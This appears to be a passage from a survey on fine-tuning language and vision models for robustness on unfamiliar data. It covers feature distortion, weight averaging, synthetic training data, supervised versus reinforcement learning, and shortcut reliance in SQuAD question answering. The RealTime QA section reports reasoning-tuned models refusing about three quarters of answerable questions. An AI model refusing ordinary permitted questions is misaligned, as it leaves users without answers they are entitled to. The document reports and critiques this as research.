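Yuan and colleagues conclude from their results on all five tasks that developers should prefer large models with in-context learning for OOD data. Over the three question-answering datasets, text-davinci-003 with in-context examples averaged 60.6 F1, against 52.9 for fine-tuned T5-3B. That lead comes entirely from SearchQA, since the two models tied on AdversarialQA and T5-3B was ahead on NewsQA. For extractive question answering, the advice therefore depends on a single unusual dataset.

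### Staying close to the pretrained model

Other methods try to protect what the model learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument for doing so, which is that ordinary fine-tuning can damage good features even while it fits the training data perfectly.

#### Feature distortion

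Take a model with two linear layers. The first, B, turns an input x into features, and the second, v, is a new output layer that turns the features into a prediction v·Bx. For a training example with correct output y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

$$\nabla_B \,(y - v^\top B x)^2 = -2\,(y - v^\top B x)\, v x^\top$$

Multiplying this by any direction u at right angles to x gives zero, because x·u = 0. Training therefore changes the features only in directions that occur in the training data.

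An invented example shows why that is a problem. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, so the output layer only has to multiply it by 2. But x₂ is zero in every training example.

If training changes only the output layer, that layer learns to multiply by 2 and the model is right for every input. If training instead changes both layers in very small steps, with the output layer starting at zero, the feature becomes about 1.6x₁ + x₂ and the output layer multiplies it by about 1.25. The model then predicts about 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It makes no errors on the training data, but for the input (0, 1) it gives about 1.25 instead of 2.

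The damage happens because the output layer starts far from its correct value, and the features change while training corrects it. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose training the output layer alone first and then fine-tuning all the weights. In the example, the output layer would already be 2 when full fine-tuning begins, so the training error would be zero and the feature would not change.

They also prove that, for linear models with perfect pretrained features, fine-tuning from a random output layer has some OOD error at every point in training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem.

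Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on ten shifts from one image dataset to another. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, and shows two of the ten out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets as examples. CIFAR-10.1 closely copies the original CIFAR-10 test set. In the DomainNet experiment, models were trained on sketches and then tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

| Method | ID average | OOD average | CIFAR-10.1 | DomainNet |
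|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 92.3 | 55.5 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 82.7 | 79.7 |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7 | 68.9 | 93.5 | 80.7 |

Training the output layer first raised accuracy on the new data by almost 10 points without lowering it on the old data, so it improved robustness in both senses. Full fine-tuning still did worse, even when Kumar and colleagues used accuracy on the new data to choose its learning rate and stopping point.

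The measurements support part of the explanation. Features moved about 20 times less when the output layer had been trained first. But under ordinary fine-tuning, they moved almost as far for out-of-distribution images as for in-distribution images (0.0167 against 0.0188). In the linear model, features in unfamiliar directions don't move at all, so that model describes real networks only loosely.

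#### Averaging weights

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) starts from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Before fine-tuning, a large version scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 73.3 per cent on five related OOD test sets. Training a new output layer on ImageNet while keeping the features frozen raised ImageNet accuracy to 85.4 per cent but lowered the OOD average to 71.8 per cent, so freezing the features did not preserve all of the original model's robustness.

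Their remedy, WiSE-FT, is to fine-tune the model in the usual way and then average its weights with the original ones:

$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

With α = 0.5, the recommended default, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.25. The resulting single model takes no more compute to run than either the original or the fine-tuned model.

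Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between a model's pretrained and fine-tuned weights. This is a little surprising, because averaging the weights of two separately trained networks typically gives a model no better than an untrained one. Here, though, fine-tuning started from the pretrained weights.

Averaging improved OOD accuracy on the five ImageNet test sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.6 points. On six other dataset shifts, OOD accuracy was 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and ID accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points.

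Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in settings such as the learning rate could greatly alter a fine-tuned model's OOD accuracy, and that the best settings could not be identified from ID accuracy.

#### Do these methods help with question answering?

Span-prediction fine-tuning starts with random values in its output layer, the vectors S and E. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, a random output layer makes fine-tuned models less robust. This may explain why few-shot prompt fine-tuning, which adds no new layer, was the more robust of the two methods in the testbed.

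But the theory also assumes that the pretrained features are good enough for the task. The features of an image network that has learned to recognise objects are probably good enough for sorting photographs, but BERT's pretraining never required it to mark the answer to a question in a passage. Training only S and E would therefore probably give a poor SQuAD model, and so a poor starting point for the second stage.

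Weight averaging has a stricter requirement, because the model must be able to do the task before fine-tuning. That rules out span-prediction models, which have no S and E before fine-tuning. Models that write their answers can be averaged, but they may have less accuracy on new datasets to preserve than CLIP did. CLIP was more accurate on the new datasets before fine-tuning than after. T5-3B was far more accurate on NewsQA after fine-tuning on SQuAD, so moving it halfway back towards its original weights could easily lower its accuracy. A large recent model with good zero-shot accuracy is a more promising candidate.

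*Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) reports tests of PaliGemma-3B, a model that answers questions about images. Unlike with CLIP, fine-tuning improved on the model's zero-shot scores on the original dataset and on both similar and very different ones. This weakens the case for keeping the fine-tuned weights close to the pretrained ones.

In the same comparison, training the output layer first scored 86.0 on the original dataset, an average of 73.4 on six similar ones and 31.2 on three very different ones. The study's proposed method, which adjusts the direction of each training step, did better on the original and similar datasets. Training the output layer first may have achieved only a modest result because PaliGemma's output layer is already pretrained, so it doesn't have the random starting point that causes feature distortion.

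*FRAMES-VQA* (2025), a benchmark for the same task, correlates accuracy with each test set's distance from the training data. The correlation was −0.78 for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and −0.80 when the output layer was trained first. Accuracy therefore fell with distance about as consistently under both methods, but the correlations do not show how much it fell.

Weight averaging is still a standard baseline for image models. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) lists its accuracy as 81.7 per cent on ImageNet and an average of 64.4 per cent on the shifted test sets, but these figures come from Wortsman and colleagues' own work, not a new test of the method.

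The large gains in image classification are therefore weak evidence about text. Both methods require few resources, and a developer could reasonably try them on a SQuAD model, but the image results do not justify expecting a 10-point gain.

### Training on several datasets

A model trained only on SQuAD learns one style of question and one convention for answers. Training on several datasets should make it harder for the model to rely on the quirks of any one, and it requires no examples from the new dataset.

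The MRQA 2019 shared task, the competition that supplied much of the testbed's data, was a large test of this approach. Competitors trained on six datasets: SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The organisers, Fisch and colleagues, scored the systems on twelve others, six of which they kept hidden until the end. The winning system, from Baidu, averaged 72.5 F1 on the twelve, 10.7 points more than the organisers' BERT baseline.

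Baidu's system and the baseline trained on the same six datasets, so the margin between them does not measure the benefit of varied training data. Baidu's system used newer pretrained models than BERT and trained them on several tasks at once. Better pretrained models usually score higher on both old and new datasets, so much of the margin may be the gain on new datasets that usually accompanies higher accuracy on old ones.

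The SquadShifts results isolate the effect of the data a little better, and there training on six datasets helped only some of the models.

Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, trained BERT-based models on one or more of ten reading-comprehension datasets and tested them on the others. They found that training on several datasets made models generalise better to new ones and reduced the number of examples needed for further training on a new dataset. The second finding may be more useful to developers, who can often collect a few hundred examples.

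Training on more datasets also changes what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). Five of the six MRQA training sets are among the 15 OOD datasets in Awadalla and colleagues' testbed. A model trained on all six will score higher on those five without being any better at unfamiliar data, so a fair comparison has to leave them out.

### Using text or examples from the new dataset

Dua, Strubell and colleagues (*To Adapt or to Annotate*, 2023) studied a harder form of question answering, in which the system has to find the passage itself. A retriever selects 100 passages from a large collection, and a second model, the reader, writes an answer based on them. They trained both on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested them on seven other datasets, including medical, legal and programming text.

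One study compared three ways of making extra training data. All three use passages from the new collection, but only the third also uses example questions with answers from it.

- **Fill-in-the-blank questions.** A program takes a sentence from the new text and removes a name or other likely answer.
- **Generated questions.** A model trained on Wikipedia questions writes a question for a passage and a likely answer.
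- **Eight examples.** A language model with 540 billion parameters sees eight examples from the new dataset, then writes one-sentence statements about about 8,000 of its passages. The prompt suits the source; for medical articles, it asks what "the doctor said" after reading. These statements become training data after filters remove many of the bad ones.

The scores below are the reader's F1. The final row is a plain average of the seven datasets.

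| Dataset | Kind of shift | No adaptation | Fill-in-the-blank | Generated questions | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (trivia) | None | 34.6 | 38.8 | 37.2 | 37.6 |
| BioASQ (medicine) | Concept | 45.3 | 49.4 | 46.4 | 50.6 |
| Quasar-T (trivia) | Concept | 34.9 | 41.9 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Quasar-S (programming) | Covariate | 10.2 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 34.2 |
| NewsQA (news) | Full | 18.5 | 21.2 | 12.7 | 23.3 |
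| CliCR (medicine) | Full | 6.1 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 19.4 |
| COLIEE (Japanese law) | Not classified | 46.8 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Average | | 28.1 | 33.5 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Unlabelled text alone added about 5 points on average, and eight examples with the large model added almost 11. Both gains are much larger than any from FreeLB. On Quasar-S, the eight-example method more than tripled the score and closed a little under half of the gap to a reader trained on Quasar-S itself, which reached 61.8.

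The method needs only eight examples, but it also needs a 540-billion-parameter model, which is expensive to run. Part of the gain must come from what that model had already learned. Dua and colleagues checked 20 generated statements for each dataset and found that somewhat more than 70 per cent were correct. The NewsQA gain is hard to judge because the paper gives the unadapted reader's score as 18.5 in its tables and 6.4 in a chart.

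#### Predicting which method will help

The "kind of shift" column comes from a test that Dua and colleagues propose for deciding how to adapt a system. In a covariate shift, the questions and passages differ from the training data but relate to the answers in the same way. In a concept shift, the questions and passages are similar to the training data but relate to the answers differently. In a full shift, both the questions and passages and their relationship to the answers change.

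The test uses 100 labelled examples from the new dataset. It compares the probabilities that the Wikipedia-trained retriever assigns to passages with the correct choices and with a uniform distribution, which would mean the retriever cannot distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones. It then checks whether the reader's answer probabilities are about as far from uniform on the new dataset as on Wikipedia.

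Dua and colleagues report that methods needing no labelled examples gained an average of 8.5 points under concept or covariate shift and 3.5 under full shift. Those averages match the table only if one takes the better of the two methods for each dataset, which a developer could not identify without labelled examples. Each category contains at most two datasets, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

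The label "no shift" can also be misleading. The test found no difference between SearchQA and the training data, yet a reader trained on SearchQA itself scored 60.3 on it, compared with 34.6 for the reader trained on Wikipedia.

On SearchQA, the 540-billion-parameter model scored 61.5 F1 when Dua and colleagues gave it eight examples and no passages. That is higher than every reader in the table and close to the 63.7 that text-davinci-003 scored zero-shot with passages in Yuan and colleagues' tests. The result supports the suspicion that large prompted models do well on SearchQA largely because they have memorized the answers. On NewsQA, where questions depend much more on the article, the same model scored only 8.7 without passages.

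#### When the retriever fails

A system that has to find its own passages needs a robust retriever as well as a robust reader. Dua and colleagues compared three trained retrievers with BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and needs no training. BM25 was the most accurate overall. Spider, the best retriever on Wikipedia, found a passage containing the answer for far fewer questions on several of the new datasets.

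Some of the trained retrievers' errors came from superficial differences between datasets. The retrievers tended to choose short passages when the collection contained passages of many lengths. They also confused the meanings of words such as "plant", which often refers to a power station in Wikipedia but to a living thing in medical articles.

A retrieved passage can contain the words of the answer without answering the question. On Quasar-S, BM25 retrieved a passage containing the answer for 83 per cent of the questions, but the unadapted reader scored only about 11 F1. Dua and colleagues examined 50 errors from each dataset where the answer appeared in the retrieved text, and in about 65 per cent of them the passage did not answer the question. For example, when the question was about the name of the president's office in the White House, the passage described a tunnel that connects to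 the Oval Office.

Extra training data improved a trained retriever called DPR but did not make it competitive on the hardest datasets. On NewsQA, DPR found the answer for 12.5 per cent of questions without the eight-example method and 22.7 per cent with it, compared with 51.3 per cent for BM25.

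## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in generative models

Nearly all the trained models discussed so far learned by imitating reference answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for good answers it writes itself. This might better preserve accuracy on new datasets, because learning from its own answers requires less change in how the model writes. Some question-answering results support this idea, but most close comparisons of the two methods use puzzles or mathematics.

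### Imitation and reward

Let π(y | x) be the probability that a model writes the output y when given the input x. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, set out the two objectives side by side. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

where y* is the reference output. Reinforcement learning maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

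where the model itself produces y and r is the reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the Super Bowl question, "Denver Broncos", 60 per cent of the time. The supervised loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and training raises that probability. Reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward also raises it, since no other answer receives a reward. The methods differ when the output also contains reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the reasoning in its training text, even if it could have reached the right answer in its own words. Reinforcement learning rewards any reasoning that ends in the right answer.

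A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one answer out of four is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the right one more likely. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the question has no further effect on the model. Supervised fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the reference output until it reaches 1.

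The advantages are also zero if all four answers are wrong, so the model has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. Lin and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often stalls on hard tasks unless the model has first trained on good demonstrations.

Developers can also penalise movement away from the starting model π₀ directly:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0\right)$$

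The KL divergence, D_KL, is larger when the trained model writes text that the starting model would rarely have written. In earlier comparisons reviewed by Lin and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning stayed closer to their starting point and forgot less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

### Search-R1

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models to search while answering. In one of their examples, the task was to name the city and state where the singer behind a fragrance called Curious was born. A model trained without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The Search-R1 model looked up the fragrance, found that it was Britney Spears's, looked up her birthplace and answered "McComb, Mississippi".

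The model writes its reasoning and, when it needs information, a search query between special markers. A program searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the top three passages to the text, after which the model continues. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training skips the retrieved passages, because the model did not write them. When training included them, the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 43.1 to 34.3 per cent.

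Reinforcement learning can train a model to search without worked examples of searching. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that supervised methods often depend on high-quality demonstrations, which are hard to collect in large numbers. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar system that uses GRPO without supervised reasoning steps.

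Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA together, then tested them on those two datasets and five others: TriviaQA, PopQA, and three that require combining facts (2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle). The table gives average exact match in per cent for the two training datasets (in-distribution, ID) and the other five (out-of-distribution, OOD).

| Method | 3 billion: ID / OOD | 7 billion: ID / OOD | 14 billion: ID / OOD |
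|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no search | 12.8 / 13.7 | 15.9 / 19.0 | 20.8 / 23.5 |
| Prompting with retrieved passages | 30.2 / 25.7 | 32.4 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 27.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.8 / 16.0 | 26.8 / 18.2 | 30.5 / 22.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 21.4 / 23.5 | 27.0 / 27.9 | 33.8 / 36.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 34.5 / 28.6 | 45.7 / 42.1 | 47.7 / 47.9 |

At 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without search had almost the same ID score, but reinforcement learning scored nearly 10 points higher on the new datasets. The ID scores are close enough to show, without a baseline trend, that the reinforcement learning model is more robust, both in its OOD score and relative to its ID score. The 3-billion-parameter models show the same pattern. Supervised fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ID score by 11 points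 but did not improve its OOD score.

The 10-point gap comes mostly from two datasets. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 53.9 on TriviaQA and 29.6 on Bamboogle, compared with 35.4 and 11.2 after supervised fine-tuning. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, the scores differed by less than 2 points.

Reasoning probably accounts for some of the gap. The model trained with reinforcement learning reasoned before answering, while the supervised model presumably learned to answer immediately, since these datasets supply answers without such reasoning. Prompting the 7-billion-parameter model to reason, without fine-tuning it, raised its Bamboogle score from 12.0 to 23.2. On TriviaQA, though, the same prompt lowered the score from 40.8 to 18.5, so reasoning without training can't explain the whole advantage of reinforcement learning.

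Both models apparently answered from memory, without passages. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the TriviaQA score by about 5 points, which may mean that it interfered with recalling facts. That would matter less when a model is given a passage containing the answer.

At 7 billion parameters, Search-R1 scored 13.3 points higher than prompting with retrieved passages in-distribution and 12.5 points higher out-of-distribution, so almost all of the gain carried over. But the comparison didn't include a model given supervised fine-tuning with retrieved passages, which might have gained as much. The new datasets also changed only the questions, while every search used the same copy of Wikipedia, so the results don't show how Search-R1 would handle medical articles or product reviews.

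The training settings made a large difference too. With GRPO and five sampled answers per question, the 7-billion model scored about 6.7 points lower in-distribution and 5.7 points lower out-of-distribution than with one. Jin and colleagues credit the smaller group with better generalisation. Since its ID score rose by even more, this looks like the usual movement along a trend, with no gain in effective robustness. (Their penalty for moving away from the starting model was also weak. With β = 0.001, a KL divergence of 10 costs 0.01, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer.)

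### Questions newer than the training data

Models may have seen older datasets such as Natural Questions in pretraining. One way to avoid this is to ask about events after their training cutoff. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used RealTime QA, a regularly updated collection of questions about the news. They compared questions from 2023, before the training cutoff of every model they tested, with questions from August to December 2025, after all the cutoffs.

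The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and received the date and the question, but no passage. Five were instruction-tuned models, and the others had further training in reasoning. The table gives averages as percentages. "Contains the answer" covers exact matches and longer outputs that include the reference answer.

| Training | Exact match: 2023 / 2025 | Contains the answer: 2023 / 2025 | Refusals: 2023 / 2025 |
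|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (5 models) | 6.3 / 5.2 | 15.0 / 14.3 | 12.4 / 24.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning (3) | 0 / 0 | 8.6 / 9.1 | 73.6 / 77.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (3) | 6.4 / 3.8 | 12.1 / 11.7 | 7.0 / 16.7 |
| Distillation from a stronger model (4) | 0.7 / 0.7 | 13.5 / 14.6 | 5.0 / 8.2 |

Models trained with supervised fine-tuning score very poorly on exact match, partly because of how they format their answers, since about 9 per cent of the outputs did contain the answer. A more serious problem is that these models declined to answer about three quarters of the questions from both years.

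Kini and colleagues count refusals as good on the 2025 questions, because the models cannot know what happened after their training. The rise in refusal rate from the 2023 questions to the 2025 questions is a better sign of judgement, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the 2025 questions alone. The rate rose by 12 points for the instruction-tuned models, 10 for reinforcement learning, 4 for supervised fine-tuning and 3 for distillation. Reinforcement learning therefore preserved most of the models' tendency to refuse more questions when the events are recent, though models trained with it attempted more of these questions than the instruction-tuned models did.

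The accuracy figures are less informative. When longer outputs are counted, every group did about as well on the 2025 questions as on the 2023 ones, probably because some questions about the news are guessable. For example, one question is which illness could be more severe in the US because of a new virus variant and low vaccination rates. The percentages also imply only about 230 questions from 2025, so the 1.4-point difference in exact match between the reinforcement learning and instruction-tuned models is about three questions per model.

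Kini and colleagues tested existing models from different developers, which differ in their training data as well as their training method. The reinforcement-learning group has no model above 4 billion parameters, whereas the instruction-tuned and supervised groups go up to 14 billion. The extra training was in reasoning, so the study measures its side effects on question answering rather than the effects of adapting a model to answer questions.

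The study gives some direct evidence of how much training changes a model. On RealTime QA prompts, the KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model was 8.5 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning and 294 for one trained with supervised fine-tuning. But it was only 12 for the distilled model, which also learned from another model's outputs, so imitation doesn't always change a model much. On prompts that test for toxic language, the figures were 346, 474 and 357 in the same order, so the divergence evidently depends on the prompts.

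### The dispute over memorisation

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, then tested it on versions of those tasks with different rules.

In the first task, a card game, the model has to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the new version. In the second task, the model follows directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "north", then had to use relative ones such as "left". Each prompt included the rules.

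On the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning raised success under the new rules from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4 per cent. On text navigation, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3 per cent. Results on the versions with images followed the same pattern.

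Supervised fine-tuning and revision also contributed to Chu and colleagues' reinforcement learning results. They started from a model that had already received some supervised fine-tuning, which they found necessary to stabilise the output format. The model also received feedback on its attempts and could revise them, and allowing more revisions improved its results under new rules.

An accuracy of 1.3 per cent is far too low to be explained by confusion about left and right alone, so Lin and colleagues suspected that supervised models were ignoring the new instructions. They reproduced the result with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which the new instructions might say that 1 means up and 2 means down. They then built fake versions that displayed the new instructions but scored answers by the old ones. On the fake version of Sokoban, the supervised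 models did almost as well as on their training task. They could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old vocabulary.

The instructions had been identical in every training example, so the models could learn the tasks without using them. When Lin and colleagues varied the action names and card values during training, the models succeeded much more often under unseen instructions, and in-distribution accuracy stayed high. Keeping the fine-tuned model close to its starting point helped less than varying the prompts, which suggests that how far a model moves from that point is not the main cause of failure in these tasks.

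Varying the training prompts did not prepare models for harder puzzles, such as those with larger grids or five cards instead of four. When Lin and colleagues added worked reasoning to the training examples, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. But they took that reasoning from the correct solutions of a model they had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. Their result shows that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model solutions found through reinforcement learning, but not that it can replace reinforcement learning.

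Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some supervised models looked poor because their training stopped too early. They trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, mathematics scores improved greatly, but scores for other abilities improved little or fell. Over eight passes, most of these other scores rose above the original model's. The table gives final scores in per cent for several kinds of training data.

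| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same problems, short solutions only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

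Training on an arithmetic game is very unlikely to teach a model graduate-level science, so the 9-point gain on GPQA probably comes from habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. Training on poor solutions lowered the model's scores on every task in the table, including mathematics.

With the same number of training steps and the same batch size, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a higher GPQA score (59.9) than one pass through 20,000 (46.8). Clear signs of harm from too much training appeared mainly with 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate.

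These gains depended on a capable starting model. Weaker models improved little or got worse, and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better. Even the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.5 model's instruction-following score fell from 51.1 to 46.9. Long reasoning also made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

Ren and colleagues' main experiments compare only supervised models, so they show that supervised fine-tuning can improve performance on new kinds of task, but not whether reinforcement learning would do better. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, filtering the examples used for supervised fine-tuning to try to close the gap with reinforcement learning in models that handle images and text.

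In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect worked steps to help. They prove that if a model has learned each step of a task but has never seen the steps combined, its expected loss on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of its losses on the steps. The constant does not depend on the number of steps. A model that can identify a fragrance's singer and find a singer's birthplace could therefore answer where the fragrance's singer was born without training on that combined question. Errors still add up over a long chain, and the bound gets looser if the individual steps also differ from those in training. The paper's experiments use symbolic tasks and school mathematics.

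### What applies to reading a passage

None of these studies trained the same model on SQuAD separately with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then tested both versions on other passages. A fair comparison would let both versions reason before answering, or neither, since reasoning may explain part of the gap in Search-R1. So far, the evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning lose less accuracy on new question-answering data comes mainly from models answering from memory.

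The problem with fixed prompts could easily occur in question answering. Prompt fine-tuning on SQuAD normally uses one template and one style of answer, so the model may not follow a later instruction to answer in a full sentence, or to answer "unanswerable" when the passage has no answer. Varying the instructions during training would be an easy precaution, but it is less likely to help when the passages change from Wikipedia to Amazon reviews, because the instructions can stay the same.

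The advice to train for longer may not apply either. Ren and colleagues' models had to learn reasoning that could run to thousands of words, while a SQuAD answer is usually a short phrase. In the testbed, GPT models lost effective robustness as the number of SQuAD examples grew and did not recover it, though that experiment stopped at 1,024 examples.

Reinforcement learning also has a weakness that doesn't show up on the puzzles. Rewarding exact matches on SQuAD would teach the model SQuAD's answer conventions, just as supervised fine-tuning does. It would also strengthen any shortcut that gives the right answer, such as picking the team name nearest to "AFC".

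## Whether out-of-distribution test sets measure robustness

A shortcut that a model learns from SQuAD may also work on NewsQA or TriviaQA. The model would then score well on these out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets but still fail on users' questions where the shortcut leads to a wrong answer. Comparisons of adaptation methods mostly assume that a model with a good OOD score will also be accurate in use. To test whether OOD scores reveal models that rely on shortcuts, researchers have measured this reliance directly and compared it with the scores.

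### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) divides SQuAD's development questions into those where a shortcut works and those where it doesn't. A model that does much better on the first group probably depends on the shortcut.

One shortcut is to choose an answer close to a word from the question. A program tests for this by counting the words between the correct answer and the nearest word from the question. The Super Bowl question belongs in the group where the shortcut works, because "AFC", a word from the question, is close to the answer, "Denver Broncos".

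In an invented example, a model's exact match is 88 on the questions with a short distance and 80 on the rest. Some of that gap could be chance, so Mikula and colleagues draw 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group to see how much the scores vary. If the better group mostly scores between 86 and 90 and the worse group between 77 and 83, they count only the 3 points between 83 and 86. This makes the estimate cautious, although they also choose the dividing distance that gives the largest gap.

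A gap can also arise because one group of questions is harder for everyone. SQuAD's development set includes several people's answers to each question, so Mikula and colleagues could measure the same gaps for people. People showed a large gap only for answer length, probably because it is hard to decide where a long answer should begin and end. Most models lost about as much accuracy on long answers as people did.

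### Ranking models by score and by shortcuts

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) applied this method to ten models fine-tuned on SQuAD. Five were among the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, and the team trained the other five. They ranked the models by exact match on five OOD datasets, then by reliance on five shortcuts, measured as the relative drop in exact match, in per cent, when the shortcut stops working.

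| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Drop across the ten models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | The answer has a typical number of words | 10.2 to 16.8 |
| Question-word distance | The answer is close to a word from the question | 4.1 to 11.6 |
| Entity match | The answer is the first name or place that fits "who" or "where" | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| Keyword match | The answer shares rare words with the question | 0.2 to 3.6 |
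| Shared words | The answer contains words from the question | 0.1 to 1.5 |

Štefánik and colleagues compared two rankings of the models using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, with a small correction for ties. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

Ten models make 45 pairs. The ranking by TriviaQA score agrees with the average shortcut ranking on 40 pairs and disagrees on 4, with one tie, so the correlation is 0.81. The ranking by Natural Questions score agrees with the average shortcut ranking on 24 pairs and disagrees on 20, so the correlation is 0.09.

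The last column below comes from a second experiment, in which the team trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset in turn and measured its average reliance on shortcuts.

| Dataset | Correlation with the shortcut ranking, when used for testing | Average drop (%), when used for training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
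| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

SearchQA and Natural Questions are therefore worse measures of reliance on shortcuts than SQuAD itself. The order of the other four datasets is much less certain. SQuAD's ranking disagrees with the shortcut ranking on 6 pairs and TriviaQA's on 4, and a different choice of ten models could easily reverse the order of these two datasets.

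The method itself also partly produces the correlation for SQuAD. Štefánik and colleagues used the same SQuAD questions to measure reliance and to compute the in-distribution (ID) score, and a model that answers nearly all of them correctly can't have a large accuracy gap between groups. BERT-base had both the lowest SQuAD score and the largest average reliance.

A poor choice of test set can change which model looks best. T5-Large came first on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, but its average drop was 4.65 per cent, compared with 3.61 for ELECTRA-Large, the model least reliant on shortcuts. But about three quarters of that difference comes from answer length. T5 writes its answers instead of marking them in the passage, so it may have more trouble reproducing a long answer exactly.

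Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting explains the two low correlations. SearchQA's passages contain markers between search snippets, and those in Natural Questions contain references, so the scores may mostly measure how well a model handles this clutter. Because users' documents are often cluttered too, a dataset that is a poor test for shortcuts can still measure something that matters in practice.

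### Shortcuts that datasets share

The training results in the table suggest that the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues tested all the trained models on SQuAD's questions, and each model trained on another dataset relied on some of the shortcuts found in SQuAD models. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD.

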